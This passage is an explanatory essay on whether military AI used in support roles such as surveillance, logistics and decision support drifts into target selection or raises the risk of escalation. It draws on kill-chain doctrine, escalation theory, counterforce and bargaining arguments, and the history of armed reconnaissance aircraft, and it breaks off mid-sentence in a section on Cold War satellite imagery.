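# Does military AI in support roles lead to combat use and escalation?

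## What counts as support, combat and spillover

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes a lot of software that is not part of any weapon. Armed forces use it, or are testing it, to predict when an engine will fail, plan supply routes, sort drone footage and summarise intelligence. These are support roles, meaning military tasks that do not themselves apply force. A combat role means selecting a target for attack or applying force to it. Governments often present AI in support roles as less dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, until recently, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the wider military uses of AI in December 2024.

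Support AI may spill over into combat use or escalation. Software that an army buys to watch a road may end up being used to select bombing targets on it, lead the army to bomb more often, or alarm a rival state into a war that neither side wanted. It may also have no effect on the fighting, or calm a crisis by providing better information. Weighing the evidence requires first deciding where support ends, which is difficult.

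### UNIDIR's map of upstream tasks

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), splits a military operation into "downstream" tasks, which are target selection and engagement, and "upstream" tasks, which come before them. It lists 18 upstream tasks in four areas, based on earlier studies, interviews and an expert workshop.

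| Area | Tasks | What the tasks cover | An AI use already feasible in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 8 | Target analysis, choice of weapon, weapon effects, collateral damage, mission plans, contingencies, manoeuvre, impact of the campaign | Offering a menu of weapons for a given target |
| Information management | 7 | Cleaning, fusing and analysing sensor data; studying forces and terrain; summarising, distributing and protecting information | Working out where a photograph was taken |
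| Logistics | 2 | Supplying and moving a deployed force; monitoring the state of people and equipment | Finding the best route and means of transport |
| Training | 1 | Instruction and simulation | Playing the opponent in an exercise |

The first four command and control tasks do not fit easily under the heading of support. Task 1 is target analysis, which Grand-Clément describes as "identifying the most relevant targets". The next three are choosing the weapon, modelling its effects (such as how a munition fragments) and estimating the harm to civilians. "Upstream" refers to timing, and a task done before a strike can still determine whom it hits. The boundary is also unclear within the study. Target selection is downstream by definition, but a footnote excludes only the last two phases of the targeting process, attacking the target and assessing the result.

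The map shows what experts thought was technically feasible at the time and up to about 2035. It does not show which armies have adopted these uses. Grand-Clément writes that upstream AI may not have the same repercussions for escalation and loss of life as AI in target selection, but that faster analysis upstream can speed up decisions downstream, and that the overall impact is unknown. Grand-Clément also suggests that decision makers may find upstream AI less controversial because it is less visible, which would make them more likely to adopt it. The study's response to the fear of runaway speed is that people still set the tempo as long as they remain in the process.

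Other classifications use different categories. Persi Paoli and colleagues, also at UNIDIR, add advanced autonomy and office functions, and point out that states disagree about what is military. Some give their armed forces policing, border control and disaster relief, so the same camera network can count as military AI in one country but not in its neighbour. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, prefer to drop the umbrella term. They treat intelligence processing, target recommendation, autonomous weapons, logistics and administration separately, and argue that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. This matters for spillover because a finding about software that recommends targets is no evidence about software that orders spare parts, even though an army may class both as support.

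### One vehicle through the kill chain

Target selection has its own vocabulary. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial Air Force slogan and later grew two more verbs, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The six steps now stand in US doctrine, and soldiers call them the kill chain:

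1. Find: a sensor detects something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view.
4. Target: staff check the restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. Engage: a commander orders the attack and a crew carries it out.
6. Assess: analysts judge the damage and whether to attack again.

In a hypothetical example, a drone films a lorry parked under trees beside a road, and an image-recognition model marks it on an analyst's screen as a probable military vehicle. In this find step, software detects the lorry and the analyst looks at the result. Almost anyone would call this support, specifically intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary or an area.

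A second program then combines the drone image with an intercepted radio signal and a satellite photograph taken that morning. The result suggests that the lorry carries an air-defence radar and gives its coordinates. An analyst agrees, and the drone stays overhead to follow the lorry if it moves. This data fusion still counts as support. But *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, requires the fix step to produce a positive identification and a location accurate enough for an attack, even though no one has yet decided to attack.

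A decision-support system analyses data and offers findings or recommendations to a person who formally decides. In this example, it ranks the lorry third among forty possible targets and proposes artillery. The seller would call this decision support. Grand-Clément's list puts target analysis and choice of weapon upstream, while the US doctrine places the choice of weapon in the target step, alongside approval of the attack. If officers work through the targets in the order the software gives, the software is in effect selecting targets, which is a combat role regardless of who formally approves them. If officers rebuild the target list every morning from their own judgement, the software's role is closer to support. The product description doesn't show how officers use the ranking, so classifying the system requires observing them at work.

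An officer checks the lorry against the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm, and approves the attack. A gun crew then fires. The officer and the crew are people acting in combat roles. Afterwards the same drone films the wreck, which is surveillance again, although it may lead to a recommendation to fire a second time.

*JP 3-60* describes the find, fix, track and assess steps as relying heavily on surveillance, and the target and engage steps as relying on force and decisions. An army could therefore use AI in four of the six steps and truthfully say that none of it decides on an attack. An armed drone can also remove the physical separation between surveillance and force, because it carries both sensor and weapon. One aircraft can then complete all six steps, with what the doctrine calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

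People disagree about what AI does to this chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* presents AI as a way to shorten every stage without replacing any. According to the ministry, coordinating fire by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or more from detection to the first shot, and a human still makes the final decision to engage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, describes a string of different algorithms that feed one another, each with its own flaws. She was commenting on *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's joint report with the monitoring group Airwars. Both descriptions can be true of one system. How much those flaws matter depends largely on whether a later step can catch an earlier mistake. The radio intercept can expose a wrong label on the lorry if it is independent evidence. But if the second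 program accepts the label "military vehicle" without checking it, the mistake carries forward and appears better supported than before. Khlaaf adds that people tend to accept a recommendation without corroborating it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Where this bias is strong, the officer's approval is a weaker check than the six-step diagram suggests.

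### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, provides the standard definition of escalation, which is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence alone is not enough. By their account, the first great fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 did far more damage than any later air attack, including Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. The American campaign against Japanese shipping grew from near insignificance until it had wrecked the Japanese economy, but no single sinking marked a new phase of the war. If AI-assisted targeting expands, it could easily do so in the same way, in steps too small for anyone to object to.

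*Understanding Escalation*, a later RAND study by Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), lists several forms of escalation: spread to new areas, more extreme aims, a higher level of violence, and more advanced or destructive weapons and techniques. It concludes that no single number can express the risk of escalation, because that risk depends so much on perception.

Morgan and colleagues distinguish three routes to escalation, and the lorry can illustrate each:

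- Deliberate escalation is a choice, made to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. A government that has spared the enemy's home territory for months orders a strike on the radar lorry there, as a warning.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the adversary to see it as escalatory. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia picked Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target on purely practical grounds, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the choice as a major escalation. To the gunners the lorry is one vehicle among forty. To the enemy, losing a radar may look like the opening of a bombing campaign.
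- Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or from poor control of one's own forces. The lorry belonged to a farmer, or it was standing on the wrong side of a border.

AI would affect these routes at different points. Better software might reduce errors of accuracy, such as misidentifying a lorry. Inadvertent escalation could still occur when a program identifies the radar correctly and ranks it by military value, because the ranking may not account for how the enemy will interpret its loss.

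"Truly inadvertent wars are rare", according to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the website of MIT's Center for International Studies, and few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious reason to doubt that software would start a war by accident, but a weaker objection to the claim that it could worsen a dispute short of war or widen a war already under way. Morgan and colleagues also hold people responsible, writing that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but they add that technology which lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster.

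### Three meanings of spillover

"Spillover" can mean three separate things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

A change of use occurs when someone introduces a system for support and later uses it to select or attack targets. To confirm it, a researcher needs the original contract or order stating the system's purpose, and a later contract, manual or operator's account showing that the same system was used to choose targets. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, is the case people cite most. A claim that the use changed is wrong if the system spends years in service without anyone using its output to pick targets, or if the system was for targeting from the start and the original label was wrong.

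A system can affect strikes while staying in a support role. The army may strike more or less often, faster or slower, or hit different people. The relevant evidence is the number of strikes, the time from detection to fire, the kinds of target and the number of civilians harmed. Speeding up one step does not necessarily speed up the whole process. Suppose analysts find thirty vehicles a day, officers can clear twenty for attack, and the guns have shells for ten, so the army makes ten strikes. If software triples the number of vehicles found, the army still makes ten strikes, though perhaps on different vehicles. If the guns then get shells for a hundred, clearance limits the strikes to twenty, and with ninety vehicles waiting, the officers face obvious pressure to clear them faster.

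That pressure matters because staff make the checks during the target step. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* notes that this step can be the longest of the six because staff must satisfy so many requirements, and warns that compressing the decision leaves less time for coordination. When staff rush, they may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, which can raise the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Support AI can also prevent a strike, for example when a better image shows that the lorry is a farmer's.

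A military AI system affects escalation if it changes the chance that a dispute between its user and an adversary starts, intensifies or widens. The best evidence would be records showing that the adversary's leaders acted because of the system or something it made possible. Experiments that give decision makers the same crisis with and without AI can also help. The case that a system affects escalation is weaker if such experiments find no difference, or if rivals knew of the system and did not change their behavior. The effect may also be calming, for instance when early warning shows that a feared attack is not coming.

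These effects can occur separately. Drones that only observe a rival's missile bases could frighten that rival without firing a shot. During a full-scale war, faster targeting might double the number of strikes without crossing any threshold that either side cares about.

### What "tends to" requires

Whether support AI tends to cause any of this depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes directly. Comparing counts from before and after adoption is a bad substitute, because armies adopt new systems when they expect to fight or are already fighting. For example, a brigade might carry out 40 strikes a month before it receives a new analysis system and 100 a month afterwards, while a similar brigade without the system goes from 40 to 90 over the same period because an offensive has begun. The system would then account for about 10 extra strikes a month, not 60, assuming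 that strikes by the two brigades would otherwise have risen by the same amount. Without the software, armies would usually use more human analysts, who work more slowly and make mistakes of their own.

No public list shows how many support systems armies have introduced, so it is unclear how often such systems change use. Five well-known systems moving into targeting would suggest a strong tendency if the total were six, but a negligible one if it were six hundred.

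The well-known systems are also a biased sample. Cases become famous because of events such as a leak, a staff revolt or the bombing of a school. Journalists don't cover maintenance software that routinely orders parts for years, and they may find no trace of a crisis that good intelligence defused. Research has the same bias, even when researchers are open about it. Wood and colleagues say that they favoured systems with more public information, as anyone working from open sources must. Mazarr and colleagues chose six historical cases in which escalatory dynamics were present, from the Suez crisis to the American destruction of a satellite in 2008. That is a reasonable way to learn how escalation works, but it cannot show how often similar situations did not escalate.

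Some support systems have presumably moved into targeting without the public knowing, so there are probably more cases than outsiders can count, even though the famous ones may overstate the rate of spillover. A well-documented case can still prove that a support system can move into combat use and show how that happens, but it can't show how many systems do.

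## Theories of how support systems raise or lower the risk of escalation

Theories about surveillance, warning and the risk of war grew out of the study of nuclear deterrence, and most are older than modern AI. Scholars disagree mainly about whether a state's clearer view of its adversary would calm both sides or weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

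The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, examined the dangers in its project On the Radar. Hersman, Younis and colleagues, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, describe three pathways from surveillance to escalation:

- Provocation: the observed state mistakes surveillance for part of an attack, or the observing state discovers a chance to strike first and takes it.
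- Entanglement: leaders cannot tell a threat to their conventional forces from a threat to their nuclear forces.
- Information complexity: leaders cannot sort or interpret what the sensors send them, so they freeze or fall back on what they already believed.

All three can happen while the software stays in its support role.

### Counterforce

A counterforce attack aims to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making such attacks more feasible. The argument runs as follows:

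1. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker.
2. States protect their weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for instance), by concealing them and by having many.
3. Accurate missiles now defeat hardening, better sensors and data processing erode concealment, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.
4. Disarming strikes therefore become more feasible. A stronger state may attempt one in a crisis, and a weaker state that fears one will raise its alert level and build more weapons.

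Support AI enters at step 3. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press lists five trends in remote sensing and considers computing power perhaps the most important, because AI helps analysts pick concealed and moving targets out of background noise. Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, adds that conventional military power and counterforce depend on the same surveillance and precision weapons. The United States will keep improving both whether or not it wants to disarm anyone. An army that buys better analysis software for conventional wars may therefore frighten a nuclear rival without intending to.

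Some scholars accept the technical claim but argue that a vulnerable arsenal still deters, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter almost any rational leader. Press answers that deterrence also has to work on enraged and desperate leaders, and that nearly every nuclear-armed state has refused to rely on a vulnerable arsenal.

Others doubt the technical claim. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have for about 30% of hours over land. Using weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that a satellite network could see all four at once less than 1% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, and small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, so hundreds or thousands of them could watch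 the ground persistently. But software must then identify the right vehicles, and the adversary will try to fool it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to build a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, which no satellite image could have distinguished from hundreds of thousands of real ones.

### Fifty launchers

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.90, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.90^50, or about 0.5 percent.

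| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.99 | about 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | about 95% | 0.05 |

At 0.90, the attacker is extremely good at hunting launchers but will still almost certainly suffer retaliation, which supports the sceptics. The jump between the first two rows supports Lieber and Press, because a gain of nine percentage points per launcher turns a plan that is almost certain to fail into one that works more often than not. If AI supplied that last gain, the danger could appear quite suddenly.

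The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' is doubtful, and links between their fates can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the launchers travel in five convoys of ten, and each attack independently has a 90% chance of destroying a whole convoy and otherwise destroys none of it. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 0.5% to 59%. A state that parks its launchers together, or sends them all down the same few roads, can raise its enemy's chance of destroying them all in this way.

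A fault in the attacker's software would also affect attacks on many launchers at once. Suppose the attacker expects a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher, but there is a 20% chance that a new decoy fools the software and cuts that probability to 0.50. The chance of destroying every launcher falls from 60% to 48%, and the average number of surviving launchers rises from 0.5 to 5.4. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the adversary may never practise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker cannot learn how well its algorithms would work in a war, and that the run-up to a nuclear war would leave no time to adapt them.

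### The argument over AI since 2025

On a podcast that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, agreed that AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers. States hold more satellite and signals data than analysts can read, and some launchers appear in public parades, where developers can get images for training. Software could greatly shrink the area that an attacker must bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. Submarines are even harder to find because seawater blocks radar, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy also stressed that no state can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets.

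Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, reaches a more alarming conclusion by focusing on cost. He argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they were too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual labour in military engineering and cut the cost of developing and making hardware about tenfold. In his example, a defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile must spend ten times as much as the attacker, but a $100,000 interceptor would reverse that ratio. A state with a large lead in AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once.

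Cheap interceptors would matter a great deal in the example of the 50 launchers. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker can reliably shoot down five missiles, the attacker has to destroy only 45 launchers. Even with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that five or fewer survive is about 62%.

The two sides also disagree about how detectable submarines are. Pimpale expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions. Fetter and Sankaran reply that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. Pimpale would also use satellite lasers, which can detect a motionless submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to track it. In a thought experiment in a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The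 thought experiment shows that the dispute depends on whether submarines can adapt as fast as detection improves.

Present sensors give the advantage to the side that is hiding. Pimpale's forecast could still be right, because it concerns later and much cheaper systems. But his scenario also requires the weaker state to fall behind for years while its rival builds enormous, visible projects, and he lists ways to respond, including more missiles, sabotage and a treaty.

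His most worrying claim is that even if the technology does not work, governments that believe AI will expose their weapons have reason to build more of them, shorten decision times and rely on launch on warning, which means firing before enemy warheads land. The contest also extends beyond nuclear forces. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' mobile launchers can survive.

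### When defensive surveillance looks offensive

Unlike counterforce, which concerns the observer's capabilities, a second form of provocation depends on what the observed state believes. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In his account, the dilemma eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a property scholars call distinguishability.

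A state under surveillance often cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive or offensive, because a state that wants warning of an attack watches the same bases with the same satellites as one that wants a list of targets. If the observed state wrongly assumes good intentions, it may lose its weapons, so it prepares for the possibility that it is being targeted. Hersman and colleagues apply this reasoning to North Korea. If its leaders suspect that the United States can track and destroy their mobile missiles, they may treat any American surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever its mission. They may then plan to use nuclear weapons early rather than lose them.

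China has raised a similar objection to an American radar in South Korea. The radar is part of THAAD, a missile defence system whose stated purpose is to intercept short-range North Korean missiles. According to Hersman and colleagues, Chinese officials fear that the radar could also gather data on China's missile tests and weaken China's deterrent.

AI probably makes the problem worse, because a satellite that can photograph bomb racks can't show whether a program sorts images for a warning centre or for a targeting cell. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that the prospects for arms control depend on a technology's dual uses and on how far it is integrated into the civilian economy. Both features make AI harder to limit by treaty. An inspector who wanted to confirm that an image-recognition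 model only supports early warning might need to see the model, its data and the network it feeds, which few armed forces would show to a rival.

A state may also misread what its rival's software does. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the experts heard that China had integrated an AI system deeply into its decision-making, they struggled to tell whether a person or a machine had chosen China's moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that leaders may treat a malfunction as a deliberate act, because people tend to see others' behaviour as more coordinated and intentional than it is.

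The best reply is that governments can also judge intent from other evidence, by comparing a surveillance flight with last month's flights and with the movement of bombers and troops. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes a statistical version of this argument. States often send extra surveillance in a crisis but seldom go to war, so a warning model trained on past deployments would tend to classify a new one as routine. This is plausible, though the same tendency would make the model slow to flag a deployment that does precede an attack. The argument is also less reassuring to a weak state, which may find even a small chance of a disarming strike unacceptable.

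### Entanglement

James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy scholar, has done much to develop the argument about entanglement. It concerns attacks on support systems:

1. One network of satellites, radars and communications serves both conventional and nuclear forces.
2. In a conventional war, the enemy has good military reasons to attack that network.
3. The victim cannot tell whether the attack is meant to win the conventional battle or to blind it before a nuclear strike.
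4. Fearing the second, the victim raises its nuclear alert or escalates, although the attacker intended neither.

Inadvertent escalation can occur when the same satellites serve nuclear and conventional operations and an enemy attacks them for conventional reasons. The first premise, that satellites serve both purposes, is well supported, at least for the United States. Hersman and colleagues write that until the mid-1980s American early-warning satellites only watched for nuclear missile launches. Their successors also support missile defence and conventional operations, and the country has never had communications satellites for nuclear use alone. There is also some evidence for the second premise, that an enemy might attack them. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider acting against American early-warning satellites to help its regional missile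 strikes succeed.

AI can further entangle conventional and nuclear systems by combining more kinds of data in one place. If the same program finds tanks and helps warn of missile launches, an enemy that disables it to protect its tanks also damages the warning system. CSIS advises states to avoid blinding a nuclear adversary when they attack its battle network, partly because of systems such as the Soviet "dead hand", which could launch nuclear weapons automatically.

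The argument is weakest at its last step, from confusion to escalation. A victim that still has most of its satellites can wait for more information. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations of small satellites to make this possible. With 30,000 communications satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high in the sky over any point on Earth, and the owner could replace losses. The network would still serve both kinds of force, but an attack on part of it would no longer leave the owner blind.

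The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear-related infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation. It cites such an attack in India's 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack need not lead to nuclear use, but one short war can't show that the danger is small.

### Faster analysis and the time to decide

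AI can analyse a day's images in minutes, and many authors fear that this speed will rush decisions. Persi Paoli and colleagues list rapid AI-enabled decisions as a source of miscalculation and unintended escalation. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* adds that heavy reliance on AI in decisions can leave less opportunity for timely diplomacy. The reasoning is that faster analysis lets each side act sooner, and because each expects the other to do so, both cut short the checks that would have caught a mistake.

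Faster analysis on one's own side gives leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the launch, the leader has 18 minutes left. Software that confirms it in two minutes leaves 28. Faster analysis reduces the time available only if the adversary uses its own speed to attack sooner, or if commanders respond to quick analysis by demanding quick orders. Both are possible, but they depend on people and plans, and can't be inferred from processing speed.

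AI may slow leaders down. In the Taiwan exercise, Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the experts a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options. The experts wanted to know how it reached its recommendations and how these compared with the views of the people in the room, so it gave them one more source of advice to question. Leaders who had used such a tool every day for a year might question it much less.

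Hersman and colleagues describe leaders who receive more data than they can absorb and fail to decide, which gives the adversary an advantage. Others cope by trusting or rejecting the machine based on what they already think of technology. Information complexity can therefore lead to rushed, late or prejudiced decisions. Hersman and colleagues do not say which is most likely.

### False detections

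Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person receives bad information. NTI (2025), a nuclear security non-profit, raises this concern about AI and nuclear command. Arithmetic shows that a detection system can look accurate and still mislead.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are hostile. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the hostile vehicles. If its specificity is also 95%, it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and assumes that an alarm is 95% likely to be correct greatly overestimates the chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile.

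The problem arises because hostile vehicles are rare. If half the vehicles were hostile, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The same software can therefore perform well on a column of enemy armour and badly on a civilian road.

The detector is still useful as a filter because it cuts 10,000 vehicles to 590 for a closer look. Suppose a second sensor, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first's, then checks the 590. About 90 true alarms and 25 false ones remain, so roughly 78% are now right. The check adds nothing if the second system repeats the first one's errors, as with the mislabelled lorry in the kill chain. The danger of escalation therefore depends on what happens between the alarm and the order, including how readily officers defer to the machine. Experimenters have tested this deference.

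Real nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm from a warning system will be false, even if the system is excellent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the night of September 26, 1983, when a Soviet system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. The paper also notes that AI could make early warning more accurate and less likely to miss a real attack, which would make a surprise attack less attractive.

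### How observation could prevent a war

The main argument that support systems lower the risk of escalation builds on the work of the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In his account, bargaining can still fail because each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff.

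Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. If both believe that state A would win with probability 0.6, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. If instead A thinks its chance is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, A will accept no less than 70 and B will concede no more than 60, so no deal is acceptable to both. Surveillance that showed both states the true military balance would make a deal possible again.

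CSIS argues that writers on AI and inadvertent escalation overlook how better information can reduce tension. Lonergan agrees that more accurate inferences about an adversary would help deterrence, provided the algorithms are reliable.

But sensors can count tanks more easily than they can measure resolve, and surveillance usually informs only its owner. If state A learns that it is stronger than state B realises, A will correctly demand more and B will still refuse, so one-sided knowledge can widen the disagreement. Fearon also argued that states can go to war because they cannot make believable promises, a problem that information doesn't solve. For example, a state that could disarm its rival cannot easily convince the rival that it never will.

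Better warning can also lower the risk of escalation. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking only because it expects the other to. If satellites show that the rival's bombers are still parked and its launchers still in their sheds, a frightened government can wait. Fetter and Sankaran think that better observation makes surprise less likely and can reduce the worst-case guesses that feed arms races. But they also think it can encourage an attack. When a satellite shows launchers preparing to leave their base, a nervous state gets a warning, but an aggressive state learns that it has perhaps an hour to destroy them before they scatter.

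The effect of transparency depends largely on whether both sides' weapons could survive an attack. Hersman and colleagues argue that transparency is stabilising between great powers with secure arsenals but can be destabilising when one side's arsenal is much weaker. This distinction resolves much of the dispute between counterforce theorists and transparency theorists, who often have different pairs of states in mind.

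The analyst Edward Geist, whom Lonergan discusses, thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps armies mislead one another. That would protect hidden launchers and so weaken the case for counterforce, but it would also remove the clear view that Fearon's argument needs.

### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories lead to different expectations about what governments will do.

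| Event | Expected if the risk-raising theories are right | Expected if the calming theories are right |
|---|---|---|
| A state learns that its rival can track its launchers | The state builds more launchers, disperses them more often or plans to launch on warning | The state keeps its numbers and alert level as they were |
| A rival sends extra surveillance in a crisis | The observed state jams it, fires on it or readies its forces | The observed state tolerates it or displays its forces openly |
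| An attack disables a dual-use satellite in a conventional war | The victim raises its nuclear alert | The victim treats the loss as part of the conventional war |
| Leaders begin to receive faster analysis | They decide sooner and make fewer checks | They use the extra time for more checks |
| A detector raises an alarm | Orders follow before a second source confirms it | Orders wait, and officers dismiss more false alarms |

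Comparing pairs of states would be more informative than looking at any single case. If the counterforce argument is right, support systems should raise the risk of escalation most where one side has a small or exposed arsenal. If the bargaining argument is right, the risk should fall furthest where the two sides disagreed most about their relative strength and both can see the new evidence.

An event can match a theory's prediction but have a different cause. Press notes that China long accepted a vulnerable arsenal and then began to build one that could reliably retaliate. The counterforce theory predicts that a state will do this if it fears better American sensors. But Press links the change to China's growing power and ambition, and a richer China might have built more missiles even without that fear.

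## What earlier reconnaissance technology did to conflict

States have used aircraft to observe armies for more than a century, and satellites since 1960. That is long enough to see which of these systems later carried weapons and whether the states that used them entered more or fewer conflicts.

### From camera to missile

Italy was the first country to use aeroplanes in war, against the Ottoman Empire in Libya in 1911. An Italian pilot flew the first reconnaissance sortie on 23 October. Nine days later, on 1 November, another pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs by hand on an Ottoman camp.

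The First World War repeated the sequence on a far larger scale. In August 1914 the armies used their aeroplanes mainly as scouts. A few weeks later French and British airmen saw the German First Army turn east of Paris, which helped the French command decide to counter-attack on the Marne. Aerial observation was so useful that each side wanted to deny it to the other, and crews began to carry pistols and carbines. On 5 October 1914 a French observer, Louis Quénault, shot down a German two-seater with a machine gun. By the summer of 1915 German pilots had a gun that fired between the turning propeller blades. Specialised fighters followed, and much of their work was to protect or destroy the aircraft that took photographs and directed artillery.

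The Predator, an American surveillance drone, was armed because it could find targets that other weapons were too slow to hit. It first flew in 1994 and was sending back video from Bosnia a year later. During the Kosovo war of 1999, engineers added a laser so that its operators could mark targets for other aircraft to bomb. In the autumn of 2000, a Predator over Afghanistan filmed a tall man in white whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden. The nearest usable weapons were cruise missiles at sea, which needed hours to reach him. In February 2001, the US Air Force test-fired a Hellfire anti-tank missile from a Predator in Nevada, and on 7 October, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a Predator crew fired one in combat. In 2002, the Air Force renamed the aircraft from RQ-1 to MQ-1, replacing the R for reconnaissance with an M for multi-role.

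The Air Force armed the Predator, whose crews kept finding targets that would be gone before anyone else could reach them. Few changes of use are so well documented. But the Global Hawk, a much larger American drone from the same decade, has never entered service with a weapon. It surveys wide areas from about 18,000 metres, and its operators seldom need to hit something as soon as they see it. The U-2 has also remained a spy plane for some seventy years.

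Almost all reconnaissance satellites have stayed unarmed. The closest to an exception is Salyut 3, a Soviet military space station with cameras and a cannon, which ground controllers test-fired in January 1975. Law explains only part of this restraint, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not guns or ordinary bombs. Practical limits probably matter more, because a satellite in low orbit passes over a target in minutes, and a ground-launched missile is a far cheaper way to hit that target.

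Unarmed satellites can greatly affect strikes. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, a paper on military satellites, attributes the American victory over Iraq in 1991 to offensive power combined with unprecedented knowledge of the enemy. France had been selling satellite images to Iraq but stopped after the invasion of Kuwait, so only one side could see the battlefield from orbit.

### Better pictures of the Soviet Union

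In the early Cold War, American officials knew so little about the Soviet Union that some of their maps dated from tsarist times. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that this ignorance was dangerous because it let officials imagine a Soviet lead. Some of them, including Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, wanted the president to consider striking first.

Aerial and satellite photographs led the United States to lower its estimates of the Soviet threat. In 1956 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 new M-4 long-range bombers, but U-2 pictures of the main strategic airfields showed none. In February 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by the following year. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union, and a month later the estimate was 10 to 25. During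 the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Corona images of Eastern Europe showed only modest military preparations, and President Kennedy's advisers concluded that the Soviet Union was not preparing for a major war.

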